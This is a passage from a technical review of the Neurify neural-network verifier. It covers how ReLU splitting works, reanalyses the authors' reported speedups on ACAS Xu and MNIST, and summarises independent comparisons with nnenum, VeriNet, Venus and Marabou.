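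An ACAS Xu network could in principle need 2^300 cases, but the actual number is far lower. Only ReLUs whose input can change sign in the box count towards n, and Wang and colleagues observe that these are a small proportion in most networks. Neurify also stops splitting a case as soon as its bounds prove the property, as it did with "a off" in the small network.

Many combinations of signs are also impossible. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than the 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of signs. The solver rejects the remaining combinations because no input meets their constraints. This helps little with images, because in 784 dimensions the boundaries of 50 first-layer ReLUs can produce all 2^50 regions.

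Neurify searches the cases depth first, following one branch to its end before returning to the others. Wang and colleagues found that running time grew exponentially with both the average and the maximum search depth on 37 ACAS Xu properties and 60 MNIST properties that Neurify had proved. Neurify works on the cases in parallel and rebalances the load, as ReluVal did with boxes, and gives each thread its own copy of the linear solver.

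### Sign constraints in deeper layers

Wang and colleagues write each split as Eq > 0 or Eq ≤ 0, where Eq is the formula for the ReLU's input. They say they show a single formula for simplicity. The constraints as printed are exact in the first layer that contains overestimated ReLUs, but may not be in later layers, where the lower and upper formulas can differ.

In a deeper layer, a ReLU's true input g is not linear, but it lies between a linear lower formula L and a linear upper formula U. The solver needs linear constraints that keep every input belonging to each case. U is positive whenever g is, so the "on" case can use U > 0. L is zero or negative whenever g is, so the "off" case can use L ≤ 0. The two regions overlap wherever L ≤ 0 < U, which loses some accuracy, but together they cover the whole box.

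The third ReLU from the previous section shows how the wrong formula produces a false proof. It receives f − 1.5, for which L is x − 1.5 and U is x + 0.5. Its output c can be 0.5, since f can be 2.

| Constraint for "on" | Constraint for "off" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L > 0 | L ≤ 0 | No input is in the "on" case, and c = 0 in the other, so c ≤ 0 (false) |
| L > 0 | U ≤ 0 | The cases miss every x above −0.5, so c ≤ 0 (false) |
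| U > 0 | L ≤ 0 | c ≤ x + 0.5 in the "on" case, so c ≤ 1.5 (true) |

Even the valid split leaves the bound at 1.5. The error comes from a and b, and splitting c doesn't change their relaxations. If Neurify splits a and b instead, it reaches the exact bound of 0.5 with three cases. The gradient rule doesn't rank a and b ahead of c, though. If c is the network's output, the derivative interval is [0, 1] for all three ReLUs.

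Liu and colleagues split deeper ReLUs into three cases: the formulas L and U are both nonnegative, both nonpositive, or L ≤ 0 ≤ U. These cases cover every input, but in the third the ReLU may still be on or off, and its output can be anything from 0 to U. For c, the third case again gives the bound 1.5.

Deeper constraints also complicate the completeness proof. Once Neurify has fixed all the earlier ReLUs, L and U coincide again and the sign constraint can be exact, but only if Neurify recomputes it. Suppose it splits c first and keeps the constraint x + 0.5 > 0 for the "on" case. In the branch where a and b are also on, the input to c is exactly 2x − 1.5, so the correct constraint is 2x − 1.5 > 0. The old constraint still allows x = 0, where the formula gives c = −1.5, an impossible output for a ReLU. A solver could then return a spurious point in a case with no ReLUs left to split. The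 limit of 2^n cases therefore holds only if Neurify updates the constraints as the search goes deeper.

One way to avoid the problem is to split in layer order. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, always split a ReLU in the first layer that still has undetermined ones, so that its formula is exact and each split fixes at least one more ReLU. They argue that methods that split by gradient, in which they include Neurify, lack this guarantee and so have no predictable maximum depth. The c example supports their argument, since x > −0.5 does not force c's input to be positive. However, a verifier restricted to one layer may have to split many unimportant ReLUs before it can reach an important one in a later layer.

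### Reluplex and Planet

ReLU splitting predates Neurify. Reluplex and Planet, the verifier in which Ehlers used his triangle, both appeared in 2017, and Henriksen (2019), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, lists both as complete verifiers. He describes solver-based verifiers as combining a Boolean satisfiability solver with a linear solver. The Boolean solver handles the on-or-off choices, and the linear solver checks whether any input is consistent with them. Wang and colleagues write that Ehlers's method cannot efficiently refine its bounds and so cannot benefit from more computing power. This is a fair description of the triangle alone, but not of Planet, which can also split ReLUs until it reaches an answer.

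Neurify changed what happens between splits. Liu and colleagues place Reluplex and Planet among the methods that combine search with optimization, and Neurify among those that combine search with layer-by-layer bounds. Neurify's bound pass identifies the overestimated ReLUs and supplies the solver's formulas. The only variables in these formulas are the network's inputs, so the linear program has no variables for hidden neurons. For an MNIST network, the program has 784 variables whether the network has 48 ReLUs or 1,024. Neurify also added the gradient score, which directs the search to ReLUs likely to matter to the property.

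Neurify's smaller programs give looser bounds. A linear program that includes Ehlers's triangle keeps both lower edges and lets the solver use whichever is tighter at each point. For x + 1 − ReLU(x), this gives the exact maximum of 1 with no splits, while Neurify starts at 1.5 and must split once. Neurify therefore tends to need more cases but solves each one faster. Later verifiers went further by using the sign constraints to tighten the bounds themselves, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does inside α,β-CROWN.

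## Speedups and coverage the authors reported on ACAS Xu and MNIST

ReluVal checks each box with one pass of interval arithmetic, while Neurify solves a linear program for every case it creates, so Neurify is faster only if its tighter bounds let it check far fewer cases. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared running times on ACAS Xu, where ReluVal could already settle every property. On MNIST, where ReluVal often ran out of time, they counted the images each verifier settled within a time limit, either by proving the property for that image or by finding a counterexample.

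### Running times on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu comparison covers 15 properties. Ten come from the team behind Reluplex, and Wang and colleagues added the other five when they tested ReluVal. Four properties apply to most of the 45 networks, and the rest apply to one or two. Each time below is the total for one property across the networks it applies to. The number of networks comes from Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison of ReluVal with Reluplex.

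| Property | Networks | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Neurify (s) | Speedup over ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 54.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.48 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 | 16.4 |
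| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40.4 | 33.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 10.9 | 1.16 | 9.4 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 27.9 | 0.62 | 45.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 1 | over 172,800 | 148 | 38.1 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 2 | over 172,810 | 289 | 22.9 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 91.7 | 9.6 |

On property 1, the claim about the "do nothing" score quoted in the first section, Reluplex ran for more than five days without finishing, ReluVal took about four hours, and Neurify took less than eight minutes. Neurify settled all 178 pairs of network and property within its limit of one hour per pair, proving 141 and finding counterexamples for 37.

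The speedup over ReluVal varies a lot, and how long ReluVal took doesn't predict it. Neurify was about 32 times faster on property 1, which took ReluVal hours, and on property 6, which took it 47 seconds. The two took nearly the same time on property 8, and Neurify was 0.03 seconds slower on property 12. If every case took the same time to check, a 32-fold speedup would mean cutting five levels off a full tree of splits, and a sevenfold speedup just under three.

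### The averages behind "20 times" and "5,000 times"

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as an average speedup of 20 over ReluVal, but they don't give a formula for the average. Several are possible:

| Way of averaging | Speedup over ReluVal | Speedup over Reluplex (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 ratios | 15.7 | 14,200 |
| Median of the 15 ratios | 10.1 | 1,090 |
| Geometric mean of the 15 ratios | 10.0 | 1,200 |
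| Mean, with each ratio counted once per network | 20.0 | 1,570 |
| Total time divided by total time | 9.2 | 78 |
| The same without property 2 | 21.6 | 495 |

The geometric mean is the 15th root of the product of the ratios. It suits speedups because a tenfold speedup by Neurify on one property cancels a tenfold slowdown on another.

The claimed average speedup of 20 times probably comes from counting each ratio once per network, so that property 1 counts 45 times and property 5 once. The same method also explains the earlier claim by Wang and colleagues that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. The plain mean of the ratios in that comparison is about 2,300, but the mean weighted by networks is 216. It seems unlikely that the method would match both claims by accident.

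This weighted mean uses one ratio for all the networks that share a property, so it is not an average over individual networks. Properties 1 and 3 contribute 78% of it, and Neurify was about 32 times faster on both.

ReluVal takes 49.4 hours to check all 15 properties and Neurify takes 5.4, a speedup of 9.2 times. Property 2 takes up 66% of ReluVal's total and 85% of Neurify's, and it is one of the properties where Neurify gained least. For someone who wants to check all 15 properties, tenfold is therefore a fairer summary than twentyfold. A NeurIPS reviewer of the Neurify paper also put the improvement at about one order of magnitude.

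The claimed speedup over Reluplex is harder to reconcile with the data. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that Neurify is 5,000 times faster than Reluplex "on average", but in their results that it is "up to" 5,000 times faster. Both wordings remain in the conference proceedings version, and their poster gives the number without either qualifier.

Neither "up to 5,000 times faster" nor "5,000 times faster on average" matches the table's comparison of Neurify with Reluplex. Neurify was more than 5,000 times faster on five properties (6, 10, 11, 12 and 14). On property 6 it was almost 149,000 times faster, taking 1.48 seconds where Reluplex took 61 hours. The plain mean speedup is 14,200, and property 6 accounts for 70% of it. Without property 6, the mean falls to about 4,500, the closest of the calculated averages to 5,000.

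The Reluplex speedups are also minimums, because Reluplex timed out on properties 1, 7, 13 and 14. It probably timed out on property 8 too, where its printed time is 43,200.01 seconds, just over 12 hours, although Wang and colleagues don't mark it as a timeout. On property 2, rounding errors led Reluplex to report counterexamples for two safe networks, so it stopped early on both. The printed speedup for that property is "more than 8", but dividing the printed times gives 7.5.

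### How comparable the times are

The ReluVal and Reluplex times match those in the ReluVal paper to the last digit. A program running on many cores will almost never take the same time twice to a hundredth of a second, so Wang and colleagues seem to have copied the old times instead of rerunning the programs.

The ReluVal paper lists 16 cores in its description of the setup, but its abstract mentions an 8-core machine. Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on 8 cores, so the computers may have differed. If ReluVal really had 16, the table understates Neurify's advantage, though probably by no more than a factor of two.

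The sets of networks may also have differed. For property 2, the ReluVal comparison leaves out the two networks on which Reluplex had made errors, leaving 176 cases in all. Neurify settled 178, and the two extra cases are probably those networks. If Neurify's time for property 2 includes them, its speedup there is slightly greater than 7.1.

Both of these differences would make the table understate Neurify's speedup over ReluVal, but a third may inflate both programs' speedups over Reluplex. Wang and colleagues describe solver-based verifiers as hard to run in parallel, while ReluVal and Neurify use every core. If Reluplex ran on a single core, up to a factor of eight of Neurify's speedup over it would come from the extra cores. That matters little when the median speedup is above 1,000, but it could account for all of the sevenfold speedup on property 2.

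Some of the speedup may also come from better engineering, since ReluVal has about 3,000 lines of C and Neurify about 26,000. Wang and colleagues credit the gain on ACAS Xu to symbolic linear relaxation and don't mention ReLU splitting there. They didn't test either change alone on ACAS Xu, so the times don't show how much each contributed. Tighter bounds should help on these five-input networks whether the verifier splits inputs or ReLUs. Wang and colleagues also write that the relaxation saves "several orders of magnitude" of time compared with symbolic intervals, but the largest speedup over ReluVal in their table is a factor of 45.

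### Coverage on MNIST

For MNIST, Wang and colleagues report how many images each verifier settled but not how long it took, so readers can't calculate a speedup. Counting images is sensible when one program times out on most of them, since a timeout gives only a lower bound on the running time. But the counts depend on the time limit, which varies between experiments from 10 minutes to an hour.

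The MNIST experiments used three fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 24, 50 or 512 neurons. The networks have 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs in total and classify 96.59%, 97.43% and 98.27% of images correctly. The limit ε is how much each pixel's brightness can change on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 10 allows a change of up to about 4% of the full range.

To compare Neurify with the older verifiers, Wang and colleagues picked 50 random images for each property and gave each verifier 20 minutes per image. They plot the results as curves without giving the numbers. Neurify settled the most images throughout, while the shares settled by ReluVal and Reluplex fell quickly as ε grew. ReluVal always timed out at ε = 5 and above.

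ReluVal's MNIST results are a useful baseline for Neurify. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on a network with two layers of 512 neurons and 98.28% accuracy, which is either the largest fully connected network used to test Neurify or one very like it. ReluVal proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images at ε = 1 and 721 at ε = 2. They reported that the share fell quickly to 0 as ε grew.

They also state that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images for changes of up to 5. They probably tested 1,000 images at each of five values of ε and counted 5,000 checks, which would be consistent with the later finding that ReluVal always times out at ε = 5. ReluVal would then have completed 1,970 proofs. Subtracting the 956 and 721 proofs at ε = 1 and 2 leaves 293 proofs out of 3,000 checks at ε = 3, 4 and 5, or just under 10%.

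The table below shows Neurify's results on the three networks for 100 images at each ε, with a time limit of one hour per image. Each cell gives the number of images proved robust, the number with a counterexample and the number left undecided.

| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs | 85 / 15 / 0 | 73 / 27 / 0 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 4 / 96 / 0 |
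| 100 ReLUs | 100 / 0 / 0 | 89 / 11 / 0 | 68 / 26 / 6 | 9 / 74 / 17 | 5 / 83 / 12 |
| 1,024 ReLUs | 96 / 0 / 4 | 87 / 4 / 9 | 79 / 8 / 13 | 33 / 6 / 61 | 27 / 23 / 50 |

On the largest network, Neurify proves 96 of 100 images at ε = 1, about the same as ReluVal's 95.6%. At ε = 2 it proves 87, against 72.1% for ReluVal, a gap too large to come from the choice of images. At ε = 5 it still proves 79, while ReluVal proves few or none. Wang and colleagues give no time limit for ReluVal's earlier counts and used different random images, but neither problem could explain the gap at ε = 5.

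The number of undecided images depends mainly on the number of ReLUs, as expected for a method that splits them. All three networks have 784 inputs, but at ε = 10 Neurify leaves no images undecided on the network with 48 ReLUs, 17 on the one with 100 and 61 on the one with 1,024. This suggests that Neurify will struggle with larger image classifiers, since 1,024 ReLUs is small for such a network.

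A larger perturbation limit ε doesn't always make verification harder. On the network with 1,024 ReLUs, Neurify settled 39 images at ε = 10 and 50 at ε = 15. A NeurIPS reviewer found a similar rise in the curves for another network counterintuitive and asked for an explanation. In the published paper, Wang and colleagues explain that proofs are easy when ε is small and counterexamples are easy to find when ε is large. At intermediate values, the bounds are too loose for a proof and real violations are still rare.

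On the largest network, Neurify found 8 counterexamples at ε = 5 but only 6 at ε = 10, although any counterexample at ε = 5 is also one at ε = 10. Either Wang and colleagues drew new images for each ε, or Neurify missed violations in the larger box that it had found in the smaller one. The second is possible because Neurify takes its candidates from a relaxed network, which approximates the real one less closely over a larger box. Starting the search from counterexamples found at a smaller ε would avoid such misses with almost no extra computation.

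### How much of the gain comes from each change

Wang and colleagues first measured the relaxation by itself. They calculated the average width of the output ranges for 100 images, each at five values of ε from 1 to 25, on the three fully connected networks.

| Network | Width with plain intervals | Width with the relaxation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 100 ReLUs | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
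| 1,024 ReLUs | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

Wang and colleagues report these reductions as improvements of 104% to 126% because they divide by the new width instead of the old one. The more important problem is that the table's baseline is plain interval arithmetic, which ReluVal had already improved on with symbolic intervals, so the table doesn't show how much the relaxation adds to ReluVal.

For that comparison, Wang and colleagues give only the 59.64% cut in overestimation error quoted earlier, and no table in the paper supports it. They refer readers to the background section, which describes the older methods but contains no measurements. The figure is plausible, given how much the relaxation reduces the error at a single ReLU, but readers can't tell which networks or values of ε it refers to.

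The widths are also hard to interpret because they include the network's true output range, which no method can reduce, and average over all five values of ε. Output ranges grow with ε, so the widest boxes probably dominate the averages. In those boxes most ReLUs may be overestimated, and even the relaxation produces bounds too loose to prove anything. Halving the width at ε = 25 is therefore weak evidence of how often proofs succeed at ε = 5.

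A more useful experiment compared the original ReluVal, ReluVal with the new relaxation, and Neurify on the three fully connected networks. Each program had 10 minutes per image and ran on 100 images with values of ε from 1 to 10. The relaxation alone let ReluVal settle 15% more cases on average. Wang and colleagues write that Neurify settles "up to 65% more cases on average compared to ReluVal".

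This wording again mixes a maximum with an average. It is also unclear whether the baseline is the original ReluVal or the improved one, and whether the percentages are of the 100 images or of the cases ReluVal had settled. If both figures use the original ReluVal as the baseline and count images, the relaxation provides about a quarter of the total gain and replacing input bisection provides the rest, though the exact shares are uncertain.

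Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting ReLUs instead of inputs, because Neurify also adds a linear solver to check the bounds and suggest counterexamples. Testing a version of Neurify that split inputs but kept the solver would have separated these effects.

Wang and colleagues also did not test the order in which Neurify splits ReLUs, although they had measured how much time the gradient rule saved in ReluVal. Their results therefore support splitting ReLUs in general, but not the gradient score that makes the refinement "directed".

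### Proofs and counterexamples on the convolutional network

The last ablation used a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on 100 images for each of eight values of ε, with and without ReLU splitting. Neurify settled 567 of the 800 cases with splitting and 416 without it, an average difference of 18.88 images per value of ε.

They report the undecided images for both versions in one table and Neurify's proofs and counterexamples in another. The totals agree at every ε, so the two tables probably describe the same runs. Putting them together shows what the splitting achieved:

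| ε | Settled without splitting | Proved with splitting | Counterexamples with splitting | Undecided with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 94 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 82 | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 42 | 86 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 45 |

Splitting helps verification most at ε = 5, where it settles 46 more images. At least 44 of these are proofs, because Neurify found only two counterexamples. The relaxed bounds are slightly too loose for many images at this ε, and a limited number of splits tightens them enough for a proof.

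At ε = 10, 15 and 25, splitting settles 85 more images, 84 by finding counterexamples and one by a proof. The largest improvement in the paper's table, 55 images at ε = 25, includes no proofs. The average of 18.88 therefore combines proofs and counterexamples. For robustness guarantees, the relevant results are those up to ε = 5, because beyond that Neurify works almost entirely as a search for attacks.

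The version without splitting may not have looked for counterexamples. At every ε it settled no more images than the full version proved robust, and at ε = 25 it settled none, although at least 55 images had a counterexample. If it could only produce proofs, the 151 extra images consist of 60 proofs and 91 counterexamples. One NeurIPS reviewer of the submission by Wang and colleagues wondered where this version's timeouts came from, since without refinement there is no loop that could run out of time. "Timeout" in that column probably means that its single pass of computing bounds proved nothing.

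The summary table in Wang and colleagues' paper swaps the two outcomes for this network, listing 91 properties as proved and 476 as violated. The detailed counts add up to 476 proofs and 91 counterexamples. These must be correct, because the reversed labels would mean that all 100 images had a counterexample at ε = 1 and none did at ε = 25.

Neurify settled all 100 images at ε = 3 but left one undecided at ε = 2, so difficulty doesn't depend on ε alone. If the images were the same, the 98 that it proved robust at ε = 3 are also robust at ε = 2, so the undecided image must be one of the two with a counterexample at ε = 3. Its nearest counterexample is probably at a distance close to 2, and images are hardest to verify when that distance is close to ε, as the results for the small network showed.

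### Verifiers as a way of finding attacks

Many of Neurify's successes are counterexamples, so a fair comparison would include programs that only search for them. Wang and colleagues compared Neurify with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which starts from a random input and follows the network's gradients towards a misclassification. They ran the attack on 60 properties of the fully connected MNIST networks that Neurify had shown to be violated. It found counterexamples for 43% of them with 5 random starting points, 46% with 10 and 47% with 20.

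Wang and colleagues had run a similar test for ReluVal on 40 violated ACAS Xu properties. The attack succeeded on 6 properties with 10 starting points, on 10 properties with 20, and on 24 properties with 50. Adding starting points helped much more on ACAS Xu than on MNIST, and the number of successes on ACAS Xu was still rising at 50 starting points.

These tests are biased toward Neurify. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues selected the 60 properties because Neurify had found a counterexample for each, so its success rate is 100% by construction. The test omits any violations that Neurify missed. On the network with 1,024 ReLUs, Neurify left 61 of 100 images undecided at ε = 10, and some of those images may have counterexamples that an attack would find in seconds.

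The attack still misses more than half of the violations Neurify finds, which is a good argument for verification. Running the attack before the proof attempt could also save computation. If it did as well on the convolutional network, it would have found around 40 of the 91 counterexamples without any splitting.

### Malware and self-driving networks

Wang and colleagues also tested Neurify on two tasks with far more inputs. The first used Drebin, a dataset of Android apps. Three networks, with 100, 210 and 400 ReLUs, classify each app as malicious or harmless from 545,334 features. They tried to verify that an attacker can't make a malicious app look harmless just by adding permissions to it. For each network they checked 100 malicious apps at five settings from 10 to 200, allowing an hour per check. They don't define the settings, which presumably limit how many features may change.

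Neurify settled 1,262 of the 1,500 checks, or 84%. On the smallest network, it settled at least 89 of 100 apps at every setting, but on the largest it settled only 26 at the highest setting. As with MNIST, the number of ReLUs mattered more than the number of inputs. Only the features that represent permissions can change, so the problem is smaller than it would be if all 545,334 features could vary.

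The Drebin results also have swapped labels, but this time the detailed table seems to be wrong. For the smallest network, it lists no safe apps and 100 violations at setting 10, but 12 safe apps and 77 violations at setting 200. Allowing more changes can't make an app safer. The summary table reverses the totals, with 458 proofs and 21 counterexamples for this network, which makes sense. If the summary table is right, Neurify produced 1,192 proofs and 70 counterexamples across the three networks.

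The second task was to verify DAVE, a convolutional network that steers a car from camera images and has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. The property was that the steering angle changes by less than 30 degrees, and Wang and colleagues tested it on ten images. They describe Neurify as the first verifier to check such properties on a network of more than 10,000 ReLUs.

On DAVE, with an L∞ bound of ε = 1, Neurify proved five images safe and timed out on the other five. At ε = 2 it proved one safe, found counterexamples for two and timed out on seven. At ε = 5 and above it proved none safe, and at ε = 8 and above it found a counterexample for every image. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper doubted that techniques of this kind could ever scale to networks the size of ImageNet classifiers, and on DAVE Neurify did stop finding proofs at very small changes.

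Neurify did better when the changes to the images were more restricted. With an L1 limit of 200 on the total change, it proved all ten images safe. It also proved all ten safe when the brightness changed by up to 10. When the brightness could change by up to 100, it proved one image safe, found counterexamples for seven and left two undecided.

Wang and colleagues went back to bisecting inputs for brightness and contrast. A brightness change shifts every pixel by the same amount, so the 30,000 inputs have only one degree of freedom. Halving all the pixel ranges together therefore creates two cases instead of 2^30,000.

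## What other groups found when they ran Neurify

Several other groups ran Neurify between 2020 and 2022, usually to compare it with their own verifier. Yin and colleagues published the latest of these results in 2022, and they ran Neurify only on ACAS Xu. Their MNIST comparison included only the three best tools on ACAS Xu, and Neurify was not among them. It is unclear whether any evaluation from 2025 or 2026 includes Neurify.

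### Few inputs: ACAS Xu

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, compared Neurify with their own verifier, nnenum. At each layer, nnenum calculates exactly which values the input box can produce and splits this set wherever a ReLU's input can have either sign, so it visits every on-or-off pattern that occurs in the box. The researchers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, using a six-core laptop and a limit of ten minutes per case. Neurify settled 173 of the 180 cases, and nnenum settled all of them.

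Yin and colleagues built their verifier, LayerSAR, on Neurify's code. They ran both on the same 180 cases with a limit of one hour, on a computer they describe as having eight cores. Neurify settled 175 cases and LayerSAR settled all 180.

The table gives total running times in seconds. The first two columns of times are sums of the rounded figures Bak and colleagues list for each network, and the last two come from Yin and colleagues. Neurify's times for property 2 exclude the cases it didn't settle.

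| Property | Neurify, 10-minute limit | nnenum, 10-minute limit | Neurify, 1-hour limit | LayerSAR, 1-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 4,695 | 572 | 108 |
| 2 | 165 (7 undecided) | 422 | 1,821 (5 undecided) | 63 |
| 3 | 451 | 93 | 997 | 11 |
| 4 | 29 | 62 | 53 | 6 |

For properties 1, 3 and 4, Neurify's times are close to the 459, 601 and 55 seconds that Wang and colleagues reported. The two outside tests differ by a factor of about two, which different computers could easily explain. Both tests support Neurify's reported speed on ACAS Xu, but neither group ran ReluVal, so the tests don't check Neurify's speedup over it.

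Every undecided case concerns property 2. Neurify left seven networks undecided after ten minutes. Five of them have counterexamples, which nnenum found in at most 24 seconds each. After an hour, five networks were still undecided, three with counterexamples and two that are safe. Wang and colleagues reported no undecided cases with the same one-hour limit. But their total of 16,492 seconds for property 2 is long enough for four networks to have each taken most of an hour, so a slightly slower computer could explain the difference.

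Neurify did best on property 1, where it was about 17 times faster than nnenum. Bak and colleagues explain that this property is violated only if a score exceeds 1,500, and on one of the networks the score never reaches 1. A very loose bound is therefore enough for a proof, but nnenum still had to visit every pattern. By 2022, nnenum also used approximate bounds, and in the test by Yin and colleagues it took 216 seconds on property 1, while Neurify took 572.

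Neurify's bounds helped less on the harder properties. For one network on which property 2 holds, nnenum visited 484,555 patterns in about two minutes, while Neurify had no answer after ten. Excluding property 1, nnenum was generally faster on cases that took more than about two seconds. Bak and colleagues conclude that methods like Neurify's had a lot of room for improvement, since checking every pattern was sometimes faster. But Neurify was faster on five of the seven cases they ran for properties 5 to 10, including property 7, where it found a counterexample in 804 seconds and nnenum took 5,948.

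Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, tested 172 ACAS Xu cases on a four-core computer, with a limit of one hour per case. Their verifier, Venus, settled 170, Neurify 167 and Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, 156. On the cases that all three settled, Neurify was the fastest, taking 2,555 seconds in total, against 5,528 for Venus and 75,748 for Marabou. Neurify ran with two threads, while Venus used two processes to split the inputs and four to solve the resulting cases.

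### Many inputs: MNIST and CIFAR-10

Henriksen compared Neurify with VeriNet, which also splits ReLUs but chooses them differently. When the solver returns a spurious counterexample, VeriNet follows the network's gradients from that point to search for a real one. The first test ran 1,350 cases on the three fully connected MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, with ε from 1 to 15 and a limit of one hour per case on a ten-core computer. The tools proved 810 cases and found counterexamples in 453. Both timed out on 81, and Henriksen excluded the other six because Neurify kept running past the time limit.

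VeriNet was about ten times faster than Neurify on most of the proofs that needed splitting. It found every counterexample in under a second, while Neurify timed out on several. The reported speedup on cases with counterexamples is 4,068 times, counting each Neurify timeout as 3,600 seconds. VeriNet had to split in only one of these cases, so almost all of this speedup comes from the gradient search rather than from differences in how the two programs split.

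The second test used the convolutional MNIST network from the same paper, with 50 images at each ε, and ran on an eight-core computer. Each cell gives the numbers of images proved robust, shown to have a counterexample, and left undecided.

| ε | Neurify | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 / 1 / 0 | 49 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 49 / 1 / 0 | 49 / 1 / 0 |
| 5 | 37 / 2 / 11 | 42 / 2 / 6 |
| 10 | 1 / 4 / 45 | 1 / 6 / 43 |
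| 15 | 0 / 12 / 38 | 0 / 19 / 31 |

In Henriksen's test, Neurify left 22% of the images undecided at ε = 5, compared with the 12% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two figures are not directly comparable because the images were different and Henriksen had fixed a bug in Neurify first. Neither tool could prove much beyond ε = 5, which matches Wang and colleagues' results.

Botoeva and colleagues tested larger fully connected networks on 100 images each, again with a one-hour limit. Their MNIST network had 1,024 ReLUs, and each pixel could change by up to 0.05, or about 13 on Neurify's scale if their pixels run from 0 to 1. Their CIFAR-10 network, which classified small colour photographs, had 2,048 ReLUs, and each pixel could change by up to 0.01.

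| Verifier | MNIST images settled | MNIST total time (s) | CIFAR-10 images settled | CIFAR-10 total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 5,953 | 100 | 857 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 26,907 | 100 | 6,899 |
| Neurify | 65 | 126,007 | 76 | 87,178 |
| Marabou | 0 | 86,400 | 0 | 86,400 |

On the MNIST images that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all settled, Neurify was about 80 times faster than Venus. Neurify's total time was still 21 times that of Venus, because it ran out of memory on 35 images and Botoeva and colleagues counted each of these as a full hour. Those hours add up to 126,000 seconds, which leaves only seven seconds for the 65 images that Neurify settled.

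This pattern suggests that ReLU splitting contributed very little to Neurify's MNIST result in this test. Neurify took 0.11 seconds per image, so it probably settled most of the 65 with its first bounds or its first few candidate counterexamples, and it ran out of memory on the images that needed a substantial search. On CIFAR-10, the images it settled took ten seconds on average, against seven for Venus, so splitting may have contributed more there.

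The comparison gives better evidence about ReLU splitting through the other tools. Venus and NSVerify turn the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each overestimated ReLU gets one such variable to record whether it is on or off. The solver then branches on these variables, which amounts to splitting ReLUs. NSVerify never splits inputs, and it settled 95 of the 100 MNIST images but only 6 of the 172 ACAS Xu cases. (The ACAS Xu figure may be too harsh, because NSVerify used up the 24 hours allowed for the whole set and may not have attempted every case.)

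Venus can also split inputs, but this made little difference when Botoeva and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with 784 inputs. Venus's plain mixed-integer method settled 98 images, and adding input splitting did not change that number. For the images that every version settled, splitting raised the average time from 38 to 43 seconds, although the total time fell by 16%.

The Marabou team also concluded that input splitting did not scale to networks with many inputs. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues therefore gave Marabou the option of splitting ReLUs. They report that the new version can outperform Neurify, especially on image-processing networks with many inputs.

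These results support Wang and colleagues' claim that splitting ReLUs is better than splitting inputs when there are many inputs. By 2020, however, other programs outperformed Neurify's version of ReLU splitting on every image network in these tests with more than about a thousand ReLUs.

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) used Neurify as a component of another search. For an image of a 7, the method checks separately whether the network could mistake it for a 3, a 9 and so on. It starts with the digit whose upper bound most exceeds the correct digit's lower bound, and stops at the first counterexample. The researchers tested 100 MNIST images on five networks with 48 to 4,804 ReLUs, using a 32-core computer and a three-hour limit per run.

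Guo and colleagues report that their method sped Neurify up by as much as "4.55x". Their formula subtracts 1 from the ratio of the two times, so at best the new version was 5.55 times as fast. They attribute the whole gain to the order of the digits, because Neurify already ignores digits that its bounds rule out. But the order can save time only when there is a counterexample, since a proof has to cover every remaining digit. The gains were largest on convolutional networks at small ε, where counterexamples are rare, so some of the gain probably comes from checking the digits one at a time, or from the separate bound calculation they wrote to sort the digits.

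### Errors, skipped layers and failed runs

The most serious report is in a footnote by Henriksen, who writes that the VeriNet team, while in contact with a Neurify author, found a bug that "could have resulted in incorrect results for convolutional networks". The team fixed it as well as they could before running their tests. Henriksen doesn't say in the footnote whether the bug produced false proofs, false alarms or both, or whether the Columbia group released a correction.

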